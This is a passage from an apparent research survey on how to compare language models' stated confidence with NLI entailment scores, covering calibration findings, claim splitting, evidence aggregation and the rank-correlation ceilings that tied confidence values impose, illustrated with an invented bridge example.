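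A third possibility is that models learn how people usually express confidence without learning when it is justified. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in models with public training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training examples worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the confidence request and the stated number. They estimated each example's influence by measuring how similarly training on it and training on the stated confidence would change the model.

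They then divided the number of comparisons in which the question-related example had more influence by the number in which the confidence-related example did. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, which fits the idea of learned phrasing. But it was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, a smaller model from the same family, so the finding does not hold for every model.

A weakness of the method is that the ratios were almost unchanged, at 0.75 and 1.41, when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the ratio depends mostly on the question, the answer and the wording of the request, and very little on the number it is supposed to explain.

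### Confidence and correctness inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in them, meaning a weighted sum that predicts some property. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters. They fitted one direction to how often a model answered each question correctly over repeated attempts, and another to its stated confidence.

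In Qwen2.5-7B, the first direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. But the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. The confidence-faithfulness gap in the title is this mismatch between a model's internal information about its accuracy and the confidence it states.

The two weighted sums can be correlated even though their directions are perpendicular, if activations tend to rise along both directions together. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* provides more direct evidence of lost information. In Gemma 3 4B, V had an AUROC of 0.55 for correctness, while a simple readout of the model's activations reached 0.81. The loss seems smaller in some larger models. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's readout reached only about 0.66 for correctness, roughly the same as a combination of the model's stated confidence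 and token probability. A readout of the same activations predicted the later decision to commit with an AUROC of 0.94.

Miao and Ungar also changed V directly, without giving the model any new evidence about the problems it was solving. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the confidence direction to the model's activations raised average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

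They also found that the alignment between the directions for confidence and accuracy depends on when the model states its confidence. When Qwen2.5-7B rated its chance of answering correctly without solving the problem, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and stated its confidence in the same response, the two were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

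Meyer and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking for confidence separately. For DeepSeek Flash, confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.920 when they asked about the finished answer in a second request. For Claude Sonnet 5, the separate request did better, with an AUROC of 0.959 compared with 0.937.

### Suggestibility

Asking a model about a claim can raise its confidence in that claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility and illustrate it with the birth year of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that knows nothing about him might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%.

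Their correction is to have the model produce several alternative claims, called distractors, ask for its confidence in each one separately, and divide by the total:

Normalised V = V₀ / max(1, V₀ + Σᵢ Vᵢ × uᵢ × kᵢ)

Here V₀ is the confidence in the original claim and Vᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. The weights uᵢ and kᵢ come from an NLI model. To prevent double counting, uᵢ is small when other distractors entail distractor i. The weight kᵢ is small when distractor i does not contradict the original claim.

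Suppose the model assigns 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990 and 0.3 to 1985. These claims all contradict one another, so the weights are about 1, the total is 1.5 and the normalised confidence in 1980 is 0.4. If the model also assigns 0.7 to "he was born in the 1980s", that claim adds almost nothing to the total, because it is compatible with 1980. Without the weights, the total would be 2.2 and the normalised confidence in 1980 would be too low, at 0.27.

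The correction works only when a model assigns high confidence to several incompatible claims. If a model wrongly assigns 0.95 to 1980 and almost nothing to any other year, the total is still near 1, so the correction doesn't remove the error.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions to test the idea. As they had predicted, the model's total confidence over the candidate answers was higher on average for questions it got wrong, although it was close to zero for many of those questions. A general tendency to say yes when uncertain would also produce high totals, so the result does not isolate the effect of seeing a claim in the prompt.

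Normalisation lowered the ECE from 0.24 to 0.17 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85. Normalising without the NLI weights was worse than not normalising at all, with an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.78. Confidence here is the model's token probability for "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct, rather than a number it stated.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated confidences for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They compared normalising separate ratings with asking for several guesses and their confidences in a single response. Normalising gave a much lower ECE (0.21 instead of 0.34 for GPT-4.1, and 0.21 instead of 0.54 for Gemini) but a similar AUROC (0.61 instead of 0.63 for GPT-4.1, and 0.60 instead of 0.57 for Gemini). It reduced overconfidence but did little to improve the ranking of answers, and a rank correlation with E depends only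 on the ranking.

Suggestibility matters particularly for long answers, because researchers often split them into separate claims and put each claim in a new prompt. Researchers who normalise V before comparing it with E should use a different NLI model for each step, since one model's errors could otherwise affect both numbers.

### How much the number reveals about correctness

Despite these faults, V usually ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would, as the table shows.

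| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Seven with 3–9 billion parameters | Trivia | 0.53–0.68 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Nine from 2024 or earlier | Medical exams | 0.51–0.70 |
| Kumaran | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, Qwen 3 235B | Multiple choice, factual and academic | 0.51–0.68 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.94–0.96 |

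Cacioli and Meyer and colleagues both took their questions from TriviaQA, so the models probably account for much of the difference between their results. But the prompts also differed, and the high values are based on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek Flash and eight from Claude Sonnet 5. Size alone does not seem to be enough to produce high values, since Kumaran's much larger models did no better on his harder questions than Cacioli's small ones did on trivia.

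Even saturated scores can retain some information. When Cacioli averaged V over the seven small models, the average had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. Averaging uses the few answers on which a model departed from its usual number. This information is about the question, though, and not necessarily about the particular answer.

Faulty labels can make V look worse than it is. Automatic scoring in Meyer and colleagues' study marked four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 as wrong. Marking a correct, high-confidence answer as wrong makes the model look overconfident. The same happens when an NLI judge gives a low E to a claim that the document supports.

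Meyer and colleagues also compared V with source documents. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Without seeing those numbers, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article and labelled each one supported, contradicted or undecided. This is close to comparing V with an outside judge of support, but the judge was a prompted language model that gave labels, not an NLI model that gave entailment probabilities.

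After corrections by hand, 83 claims were supported, 5 were contradicted and 12 were undecided. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, though one contradicted claim had a confidence of at least 0.90. The AUROC between these two groups was 0.88, but five contradicted claims are too few for a precise estimate.

People overturned 15 of the judge's 20 "contradicted" labels. They checked only those 20, so some of the claims labelled as supported may also be wrong. The AUROC also leaves out the 12 claims that the articles did not settle. A well-informed model's V and a good judge's E can differ most on claims of that kind, like the claim that DiCaprio stars in *Inception*.

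## How is a fair comparison set up?

To compare stated confidence (V) with an entailment probability (E), researchers need both numbers for the same claims, and neither number should influence the other. They can work in this order:

1. Decide whether the study is about support or correctness.
2. Choose the questions and the source documents.
3. Have the model answer the questions.
4. Split each answer into claims that make sense on their own.
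5. Ask the model for its confidence in each claim.
6. Choose the premise for each claim.
7. Score each premise and claim with the NLI judge.
8. Have people label a sample of the claims.
9. Analyse the results according to a plan written before step 3.

### Matching the two questions

Researchers can ask a model "How likely is this claim to be true?" or "How strongly does this passage support this claim?" For the claim about DiCaprio and the passage that names only the director of *Inception*, a good answer to the first question is about 99%, and a good answer to the second is close to 0. The table shows which E each question matches.

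| Question to the model | Passage in view? | What V estimates | Matching E |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this claim to be true? | No | Correctness (T), from what the model learned in training | E with a verified reference answer as premise |
| How likely is this claim to be true? | Yes | Correctness, from training and the passage together | The same |
| How strongly does this passage support this claim? | Yes | Support (S) | E with the same passage as premise |

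Even the third row does not exactly match E, because "how strongly" suggests a degree of support, which E does not measure. A closer wording is "How likely is it that a careful reader would say this passage supports the claim?"

A model that answers the support question is doing the same task as the judge, so a high correlation would mean that two judges agree about a passage. That is useful to know, but most people who ask a model for its confidence are asking how likely a claim is to be true. Anyone who hopes to use that ordinary confidence as an easy way to flag unsupported claims has to compare it with E directly.

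### Questions and answers

The questions must lead to enough unsupported claims. When Meyer and colleagues compared 100 claims with Wikipedia, only 5 contradicted the article. At that rate, a study would need 1,000 claims to find 50 contradictions. One remedy is to include obscure subjects. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* uses a dataset of 601 people with Wikipedia pages and also tests separately on 198 of the less well-known ones. A model without the page is more likely to invent facts about these people. Results for famous and obscure people should also be reported separately, because a difference in difficulty between the groups can by itself produce a correlation between confidence and entailment.

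Researchers also have to decide whether the model sees the source document while it answers. If it does, most of its claims may restate the document, which would make E high for nearly every claim. Without the document, the model's claims come from what it learned in training, and E will probably vary more.

### Claims that stand alone

One confidence score for a whole answer is too coarse. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer with four claims, three correct. A reader can't tell from an overall confidence of 0.7 which claim to doubt. The researchers therefore use a language model to split each answer into claims of at most 15 words and replace the pronouns.

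*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) defines the two operations involved in splitting. Decomposition divides a sentence into simpler claims. Decontextualisation adds whatever a claim needs to make sense without the surrounding text. Together they turn "Nolan wrote and directed it" into "Christopher Nolan wrote *Inception*" and "Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*". Without decontextualisation, the second claim would be "Nolan directed it", which a judge could match to a passage about another of his films.

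Some sentences contain no factual claim to check. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating the examples and hypotheticals in long answers as factual claims can penalise a model unfairly. The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore allows the replies "No verifiable claim" and "Cannot be decontextualized".

The splitting model also makes mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims made from them. Eleven had problems, and in five of these the claim's meaning had shifted slightly from the original. Correcting the faulty splits changed the affected segments' scores by 0.07 on average, so the errors were mostly minor. Researchers can also test whether each claim follows from its source sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation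 of Factual Claims* (2025) does this with a prompted language model, whose judgments the researchers compared with their own labels for 80 claims. For the two best splitting methods, 99% of the claims passed.

### Removing hedges before the judge reads the claim

A model may write "I'm about 60% sure that Nolan directed *Inception*." No encyclopaedia article entails that sentence, because none describes how sure the model is. A judge that reads it literally would label it "neutral" and give it a low E, even when the article fully supports the claim that Nolan directed the film. Hedged claims usually have a low V too, so leaving the hedges in can create a false correlation between V and E. The judge should therefore receive only "Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*."

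However, some hedges are part of the claim. If a trial report concludes that a drug may reduce the risk of stroke, the report supports "the drug may reduce the risk of stroke" but not "the drug reduces the risk of stroke". The splitting prompt should remove words about the model's own certainty and keep words about the uncertainty of the evidence.

Researchers can score the hedges separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, based only on its tone and hedging and not on whether its content is right.

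### The alignment rule

The model's stated confidence, the judge's entailment probability and any human label must all refer to the same claim. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) calls this the alignment rule and measures what happens when a study breaks it. The paper's second score was token probability rather than entailment probability, so the effects it found may differ in size with an NLI judge, but the same rule applies.

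Kim and Kang tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence in that answer in the same reply. The token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Kim and Kang then deliberately mismatched the measures by taking the token score from the dataset's reference answer while keeping the stated confidence and correctness label for the model's own answer.

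Under the prompt that had produced the model's answer, the average token score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, and the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated confidence and token score changed by 0.22 on average. With the token score measured after the bare question instead, each change was only about 0.05. The effect is larger under the first prompt because the model selected its own answer there for being probable, and a different string does not have that advantage.

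The mistake also made the token score look better at ranking answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 under the original prompt, because the reference answer tended to be probable when the model was right and improbable when it was wrong. A researcher who saw only the AUROC might think the broken comparison was an improvement.

The equivalent mistake is easy to make with an NLI judge. A model might state 90% confidence in a sentence with two claims, but the splitting program then separates them and the judge scores only the first. Or the splitting program might correct a wrong date, so that E applies to the corrected claim and V to the original.

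Changing the wording of a correct answer can change a model's stated confidence. Many TriviaQA answers have several accepted forms. When Kim and Kang supplied two different correct forms, the models' stated confidence was 0.15 higher on average for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative on its list. The safest procedure is to finish splitting and editing the claims first, then give exactly the same text to the model for V and to the judge for E.

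### When to ask for confidence

A model can state its confidence before it answers, with the answer, or in a later request. Confidence stated beforehand is unsuitable here because there is no claim yet for the judge to score. *CALIBER* (2026) treats it as the probability that the model will solve the problem, not the probability that a particular answer is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and more predictive of correctness than confidence stated beforehand in nearly all settings. The gains were generally modest, and largest in mathematics.

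Asking for confidence together with the answer works well for short answers that make a single claim. For longer answers, the number applies to the original sentence or the whole answer, so the claims split from it have no V of their own. Asking about each claim later gives each one a V, but the model may no longer have access to whatever it used to judge its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether a model computes its confidence while answering or only when someone asks for it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites experiments that support the first possibility. If that is right, a claim in a new conversation could get a different V from the same claim in the original one.

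When Kim and Kang put each model's own short answer back into the same prompt and had it write only the probability, about 97% of the values stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring for short answers, but they kept the original prompt and format, so the result does not extend to a new conversation with a rewritten claim. They also cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user. The request should therefore present every claim the same way, preferably without attributing it to anyone.

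With a later request, researchers can also ask about claims the model did not make, such as altered versions of its own. Stated confidence may hardly change when the claim is altered. In Kim and Kang's tests, the correct reference answer received only 0.06 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%.

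The model can state its confidence with or without seeing the passage. If it doesn't see the passage, V depends only on the model and the claim, so any relation with E must come from what the model learned in training or from features of the claim. If it does, both scores can respond to the same text, as they would in a system that answers from retrieved documents, but V may also change just because there is more text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that two eight-billion-parameter models became more confident on average when two unhelpful passages accompanied the one with the answer. A study that collects V both ways should use separate conversations, so that the first number does not influence the second, and should show the model exactly the passages that the judge receives.

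### Choosing the passages

When a source document is too long for the judge, a search program usually picks out a few passages, and E is low whenever the program misses the relevant one. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, measured how often search misses the evidence, using 166 scientific claims for which people had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was marked for 56% of the claims. The top five included at least one marked sentence for 94%, so the judge saw none of the marked evidence for the other 6%.

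Researchers should choose the passages without looking at V. If they searched harder for evidence whenever the model was confident, the extra searching would make E rise with V. It is also best to use the same number of passages for every claim, because the number can affect the combined score.

### Combining passage scores

For example, R2VC, the fact-checking system by Dixit and Pandey, finds Wikipedia paragraphs relevant to a claim and has a language model write 16 candidate verdicts, each based on a random selection of up to 16 paragraphs. A DeBERTa cross-encoder scores the claim against every paragraph in each selection, and the highest entailment probability becomes the support score. If this score reaches 0.60 and clearly exceeds the highest contradiction score, the NLI verdict is "True".

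The maximum is a natural choice because one passage can be enough to support a claim. If one passage has an E of 0.95 and the other 15 have an E of 0, the average is only 0.06, but the maximum is 0.95.

The drawback is that a single false match is also enough. Suppose none of the 16 passages supports the claim, and each has an independent 5% chance of a falsely high score. The chance that at least one gets such a score is:

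1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

A judge that wrongly finds support in 5% of passages would wrongly find support for an unsupported claim 56% of the time with 16 passages and 19% of the time with four. Every claim should therefore have the same number of passages. Otherwise, a claim with 16 passages would tend to have a higher E than an equally unsupported one with four. To keep the overall chance of error at 5% with 16 passages, the error rate per passage would have to be about 0.3%.

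Errors are often correlated, because passages from one article often share the feature that misleads the judge. With the same 5% error rate per passage, the chance of at least one false match is therefore usually below 56%. Researchers can measure how often a set produces at least one false match by scoring claims against sets of passages that people have confirmed are irrelevant.

On their 166 claims, Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the top-ranked sentence alone, the maximum over five sentences, and a sum weighted by relevance. The weighted method used the ratio E / (E + C), where E and C are the weighted totals for entailment and contradiction, and left out the neutral probability. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the maximum and 0.57 for the top sentence.

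But all 166 claims were either supported or contradicted, so the test could not show how the weighted method handles missing evidence. On the main benchmark, the method correctly labelled only 47 of the 1,025 claims that lacked sufficient evidence. It labelled one such claim "Support" even though 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, because entailment had slightly more of the remainder than contradiction. A method for combining scores needs to be tested on claims the passages do not address, since a comparison with V will contain many of these.

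### Why R2VC has a separate calibrator

The highest entailment score is only one part of R2VC's overall verifier score:

score = 0.6 × entailment + 0.2 × coverage − 0.3 × excess contradiction + 0.1 × consistency + 0.1 × alignment − 0.1 × (1 − citation match)

Coverage is the average of the six highest entailment scores. Excess contradiction is the amount by which the highest contradiction score exceeds the highest entailment score, or 0 if it does not. The other terms depend on whether the candidate verdict agrees with the NLI verdict, whether its citations point to the passages with the highest entailment scores, and how closely the claim's words and numbers match a passage.

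This score is useful for choosing between candidates, but it is not the probability that the verdict is correct. Suppose the passages refute a claim, with an entailment score of 0.05, coverage of 0.05 and a contradiction score of 0.95, and the candidate verdict is correctly "False". Even with perfect values for the last three terms, the score is 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.27 + 0.1 + 0.1, or −0.03.

Dixit and Pandey train a separate logistic regression calibrator to predict whether a verdict matches the human label. They fit it on 10,000 examples from VitaminC, a dataset of claims and evidence sentences. Its inputs include the verifier score, the average log-probability of the tokens the language model generated, and the share of candidates with the same verdict.

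The calibrator's output suits a fact-checking system, which has to decide when to withhold a verdict, but it would be a poor choice of E in a comparison with V because two of its inputs come from the language model itself. If that model also supplied V, the two numbers could agree regardless of what the passages contain, because both reflect the model's own certainty. For a fair comparison, E should be the NLI model's entailment probability, without any input from the model that gave the answer. It should also stay continuous, because a cut-off at 0.60 would treat 0.61 and 0.99 as the same.

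Dixit and Pandey mark some results in their appendix as placeholder values, so R2VC is more useful as an example of a design than as evidence of how well the design works. Their review of 250 errors does point to a plausible danger for any such system. The most overconfident errors came from failed searches, which had often found a page about something else with a similar name.

### Human labels and the analysis plan

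People should check the judge on the study's own material by labeling whether the passages entail each claim in a sample. They need to see the same passages as the judge but not V or E, and the sample should include claims with high and low values of both. If the study is also about truth, people have to label correctness separately, using other sources where necessary.

Researchers should settle on their analysis before they collect any answers, because each step offers several reasonable choices. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability in six ways, combining three prompts for measuring token probability with two ways of summarising it. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, which measure ranked answers better depended on the version used, so someone who tried all six and reported one could often have supported either conclusion.

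For V and E, the plan should specify:

- the exact confidence question, and whether the passage is in view
- the NLI model, its version and its temperature
- how to choose passages and combine their scores
- what to do with missing or unreadable confidence values
- the main statistic, and how large it must be to count as agreement.

Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* makes this distinction in its subtitle, which describes a negative result from the registered plan and a "post-hoc rescue".

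### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a user asks a model about the fictional Harwick Bridge. The model answers, "The Harwick Bridge was designed by Elena Moor and crosses the River Elling. I'm fairly sure it opened in 1931, and it probably cost £200,000. It is a lovely sight at dusk."

The splitting program drops the last sentence as an opinion, removes "I'm fairly sure" and "probably", and replaces "it" with the name of the bridge. The researcher then asks the model, without showing it any passage, how likely each of the four remaining claims is to be true. The judge scores the same four claims against two passages:

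- Passage A: "The Harwick Bridge, which Elena Moor designed, opened in 1934. It crosses the River Elling."
- Passage B: "The Harwick Tunnel cost £200,000 to build."

| Claim | V | E from passage A | E from passage B | Maximum E | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Moor designed the Harwick Bridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Supported |
| The Harwick Bridge crosses the River Elling | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 | Supported |
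| The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not supported |
| The Harwick Bridge cost £200,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Not supported |

The four pairs of V and E are (0.95, 0.97), (0.90, 0.96), (0.85, 0.02) and (0.60, 0.64). In the third pair, the model's stated confidence is high for a date that passage A contradicts. The values in the fourth pair are close only because the judge confused the bridge with the tunnel. Without passage B, that pair would be (0.60, 0.01).

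## Which statistics show agreement?

In the Harwick Bridge example, how well stated confidence (V) and entailment probability (E) agree depends on the statistic. The table gives four common statistics, for both passages together and for passage A alone. Using only passage A lowers E for the cost claim from 0.64 to 0.01.

| Statistic | Both passages | Passage A only |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.24 | 0.75 |
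| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Four claims are too few for any conclusion about a model, but they make it easy to see what each statistic responds to.

### What each correlation ignores

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when V is plotted against E. It divides the covariance (the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means) by both standard deviations:

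r = cov(V, E) / [SD(V) × SD(E)]

This division removes any difference in scale, so r doesn't depend on either score's mean or spread. But r is sensitive to single points. Without the claim about 1931, r for both passages would rise from 0.24 to 0.99. It also depends on the shape of the relationship. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) point out in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that stretching or squeezing one score can change r even if the order of the items stays the same. Changing the softmax temperature does roughly this to E.

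Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it ignores the distances between scores. With passage A alone, V and E rank the four claims identically, so the Spearman correlation is 1, even though V is 0.85 and 0.60 for two claims whose E is about zero.

Kendall correlation compares the claims two at a time. It is the share of pairs that V and E put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With both passages, five of the six pairs have the same order and one has the opposite order, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Kendall correlation also ignores distances. It is usually lower than Spearman correlation on the same data, so the two are not directly comparable.

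### Perfect correlation without agreement

The statistician Lawrence Lin designed the concordance coefficient to measure whether two scores are equal, not merely related:

concordance = 2 × cov(V, E) / [SD(V)² + SD(E)² + (mean V − mean E)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient reaches 1 only if the stated confidence V equals the entailment probability E for every claim. Suppose V = 0.8 + 0.2E, and E has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then V has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The Pearson correlation is 0.018 / (0.06 × 0.3) = 1.0, but the concordance is 0.036 / (0.0036 + 0.09 + 0.16), or about 0.14.

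The concordance coefficient combines several kinds of disagreement into one number. Subtracting 0.4 from every V would make the means equal and raise the coefficient to 0.38. The rest of the shortfall from 1 comes from the narrow range of V.

Concordance can also be low when the model is well calibrated and the judge makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, a document supports 60 of 100 claims. Suppose the model states 0.95 for each supported claim and 0.85 for each of the others, which matches its accuracy in both groups, and the judge is always right. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, but the concordance is again 0.14. Concordance is therefore most useful when researchers have asked the model how likely a reader would be to find the claim supported, because V and E then estimate the same thing.

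### Plotting the differences

A plot can show separately the kinds of disagreement that concordance combines. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised a plot of the difference between two measurements against their mean. For each claim, V − E goes on the vertical axis and (V + E) / 2 on the horizontal axis. Analysts usually add a line at the average difference and two lines, called the limits of agreement, 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

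When V = 0.8 + 0.2E, the average difference is 0.4 and the limits are −0.07 and 0.87. The limits are misleading here because the lower one is negative, although V is never below E. On the plot, the points lie on a line that slopes from a difference of 0.8 where E is 0 to no difference where E is 1, so all the disagreement is about claims with less than full support. For the Harwick Bridge with both passages, the average difference is 0.18, but three of the four claims differ by at most 0.06 in either direction, and the claim about 1931 has a difference of 0.83.

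A slope in this plot can also come from saturation. If a model's stated confidence is 0.95 for every claim, the points form a steep downward line, whatever E is. The cause is easy to see in an ordinary plot of V against E, where the same points form a flat line.

### The ceiling that ties impose

Saturation also limits the maximum rank correlation. Suppose E has no ties but many claims share the same V. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, the E ranks are evenly spread, and their variance is about 1/12 when there are many claims. Claims with the same V each get their group's average rank.

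The correlation is highest when V and E never put two claims in opposite orders. Each group of claims tied on V then fills an unbroken stretch of the E ranking, and its shared V rank equals the average E rank in that stretch. The variance of the V ranks therefore differs from that of the E ranks only by the variance within the groups. A group with a share p of the claims covers a stretch of length p, where the E ranks have a variance of p²/12. Weighted by the group's share, this removes p³/12 from the total variance of 1/12, so the variance of the V ranks is (1 − Σp³) / 12.

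Because each V rank is an average of E ranks, the covariance between the two sets of ranks equals the variance of the V ranks. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the largest possible Spearman correlation:

maximum = √(1 − Σ pₖ³)

Here pₖ is the share of claims in tied group k. The formula agrees with the variance formula in Pohle and colleagues, where the sum of cubes is the probability that three randomly drawn items all have the same value. If 90% of the claims share one value of V and the rest each have a different value, the maximum is √(1 − 0.729), or about 0.52.

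| Share of claims at the most common V | Largest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.38 |
| 98% | 0.24 |

In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. With so many tied values, its stated confidence could not have had a correlation above about 0.24 with any score without ties, however well the model judged the remaining answers.

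The number of different confidence values matters less than how evenly the model uses them. Eight equally common values would allow a correlation of 0.99. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used just eight values on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. That lowers the highest possible correlation only to 0.94 or a little less. The practical effect was larger. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, but reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because there was no confidence value in between.

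Merdjanovska and colleagues also weighted the possible digits of each stated number by their token probabilities, which produced 630 distinct values on SST-2. This nearly removes the ceiling, but the new score is no longer purely the model's stated confidence.

Statistics also differ in how they treat ties. Suppose a model states 0.95 for 90 of 100 claims and 0.60 for the 10 with the lowest entailment probabilities. No other way of assigning those values would match the judge's ordering better, yet the statistics range from 0.18 to 1.

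| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman, as the correlation of average ranks | 0.52 |
| Spearman, textbook shortcut with no correction for ties | 0.64 |
| Spearman, with no rescaling for ties | 0.27 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.18 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.43 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | 1.00 |

The shortcut uses squared differences between ranks. *The population version of Spearman's rank correlation coefficient* (Hanea, Kurowicka and Cooke) gives the correction that lowers its result to 0.52. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the version without rescaling, whose maximum is 1 − p³ if a share p of the values is zero. Comparing a correlation from ordinary software with that maximum would mix two definitions.

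Gamma reaches 1 in this example because it leaves out every tied pair. Pohle and colleagues favour it because it can always reach 1 when the ordering is as good as possible. But 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs here are tied, meaning the model failed to distinguish them. Gamma can therefore look excellent for a saturated model even when V is of little use.

The square-root formula applies only if E has no ties. If both scores have ties, researchers can find the maximum by sorting each column separately from lowest to highest and computing the Spearman correlation between the sorted columns.

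A strong relationship can look weak when the maximum possible correlation is low. In *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) simulated data in which the average correlation was 0.35 and the maximum was 0.40. But in their real example, the numbers of home and motor insurance claims made by 40,284 customers had a correlation of 0.0031, which is weak even relative to the maximum of 0.17. When V is saturated, anyone looking for doubtful claims cannot separate those with the same V, even if the correlation is close to its maximum, so the results should also include the original correlation.

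### A study that reports its maximum correlations

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) correlated stated confidence with a behavioural measure of support, which depends only on whether a model keeps its recommendation when the question changes. This is not an NLI score, because it uses no source document as a premise and no outside judge of entailment.

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions with two options and no verifiable answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Each of seven models chose an option and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated each question ten times and also asked reworded, narrower and broader versions. A recommendation went into the lowest of four categories if it changed under repetition or rewording, and into the highest if it never changed. The table gives the Spearman correlation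 between category and V.

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.641 | 0.516–0.743 | 0.944 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.591 | 0.451–0.707 | 0.951 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.571 | 0.423–0.692 | 0.957 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.541 | 0.378–0.679 | 0.914 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.465 | 0.288–0.625 | 0.934 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.227 | 0.048–0.390 | 0.630 | 36% |
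| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.023–0.406 | 0.713 | 31% |

The last two models have low maxima mainly because about 80 of their 100 recommendations fell into the lowest category. But they also have the lowest correlations relative to their maxima, so ties explain only part of the difference between them and the others.

Some recommendations were unstable despite high confidence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence when asked whether an artist should sell 100 tickets at a venue with 100 seats or 750 at one with 1,000, yet both changed their choice when the question was repeated and reworded.

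This measure is closest to sample consistency, so the correlations are only indirect evidence of how well V agrees with an outside judge. They probably overstate that agreement, since a model's own uncertainty can both lower its stated confidence and make its choices unstable.

### Turning E into labels

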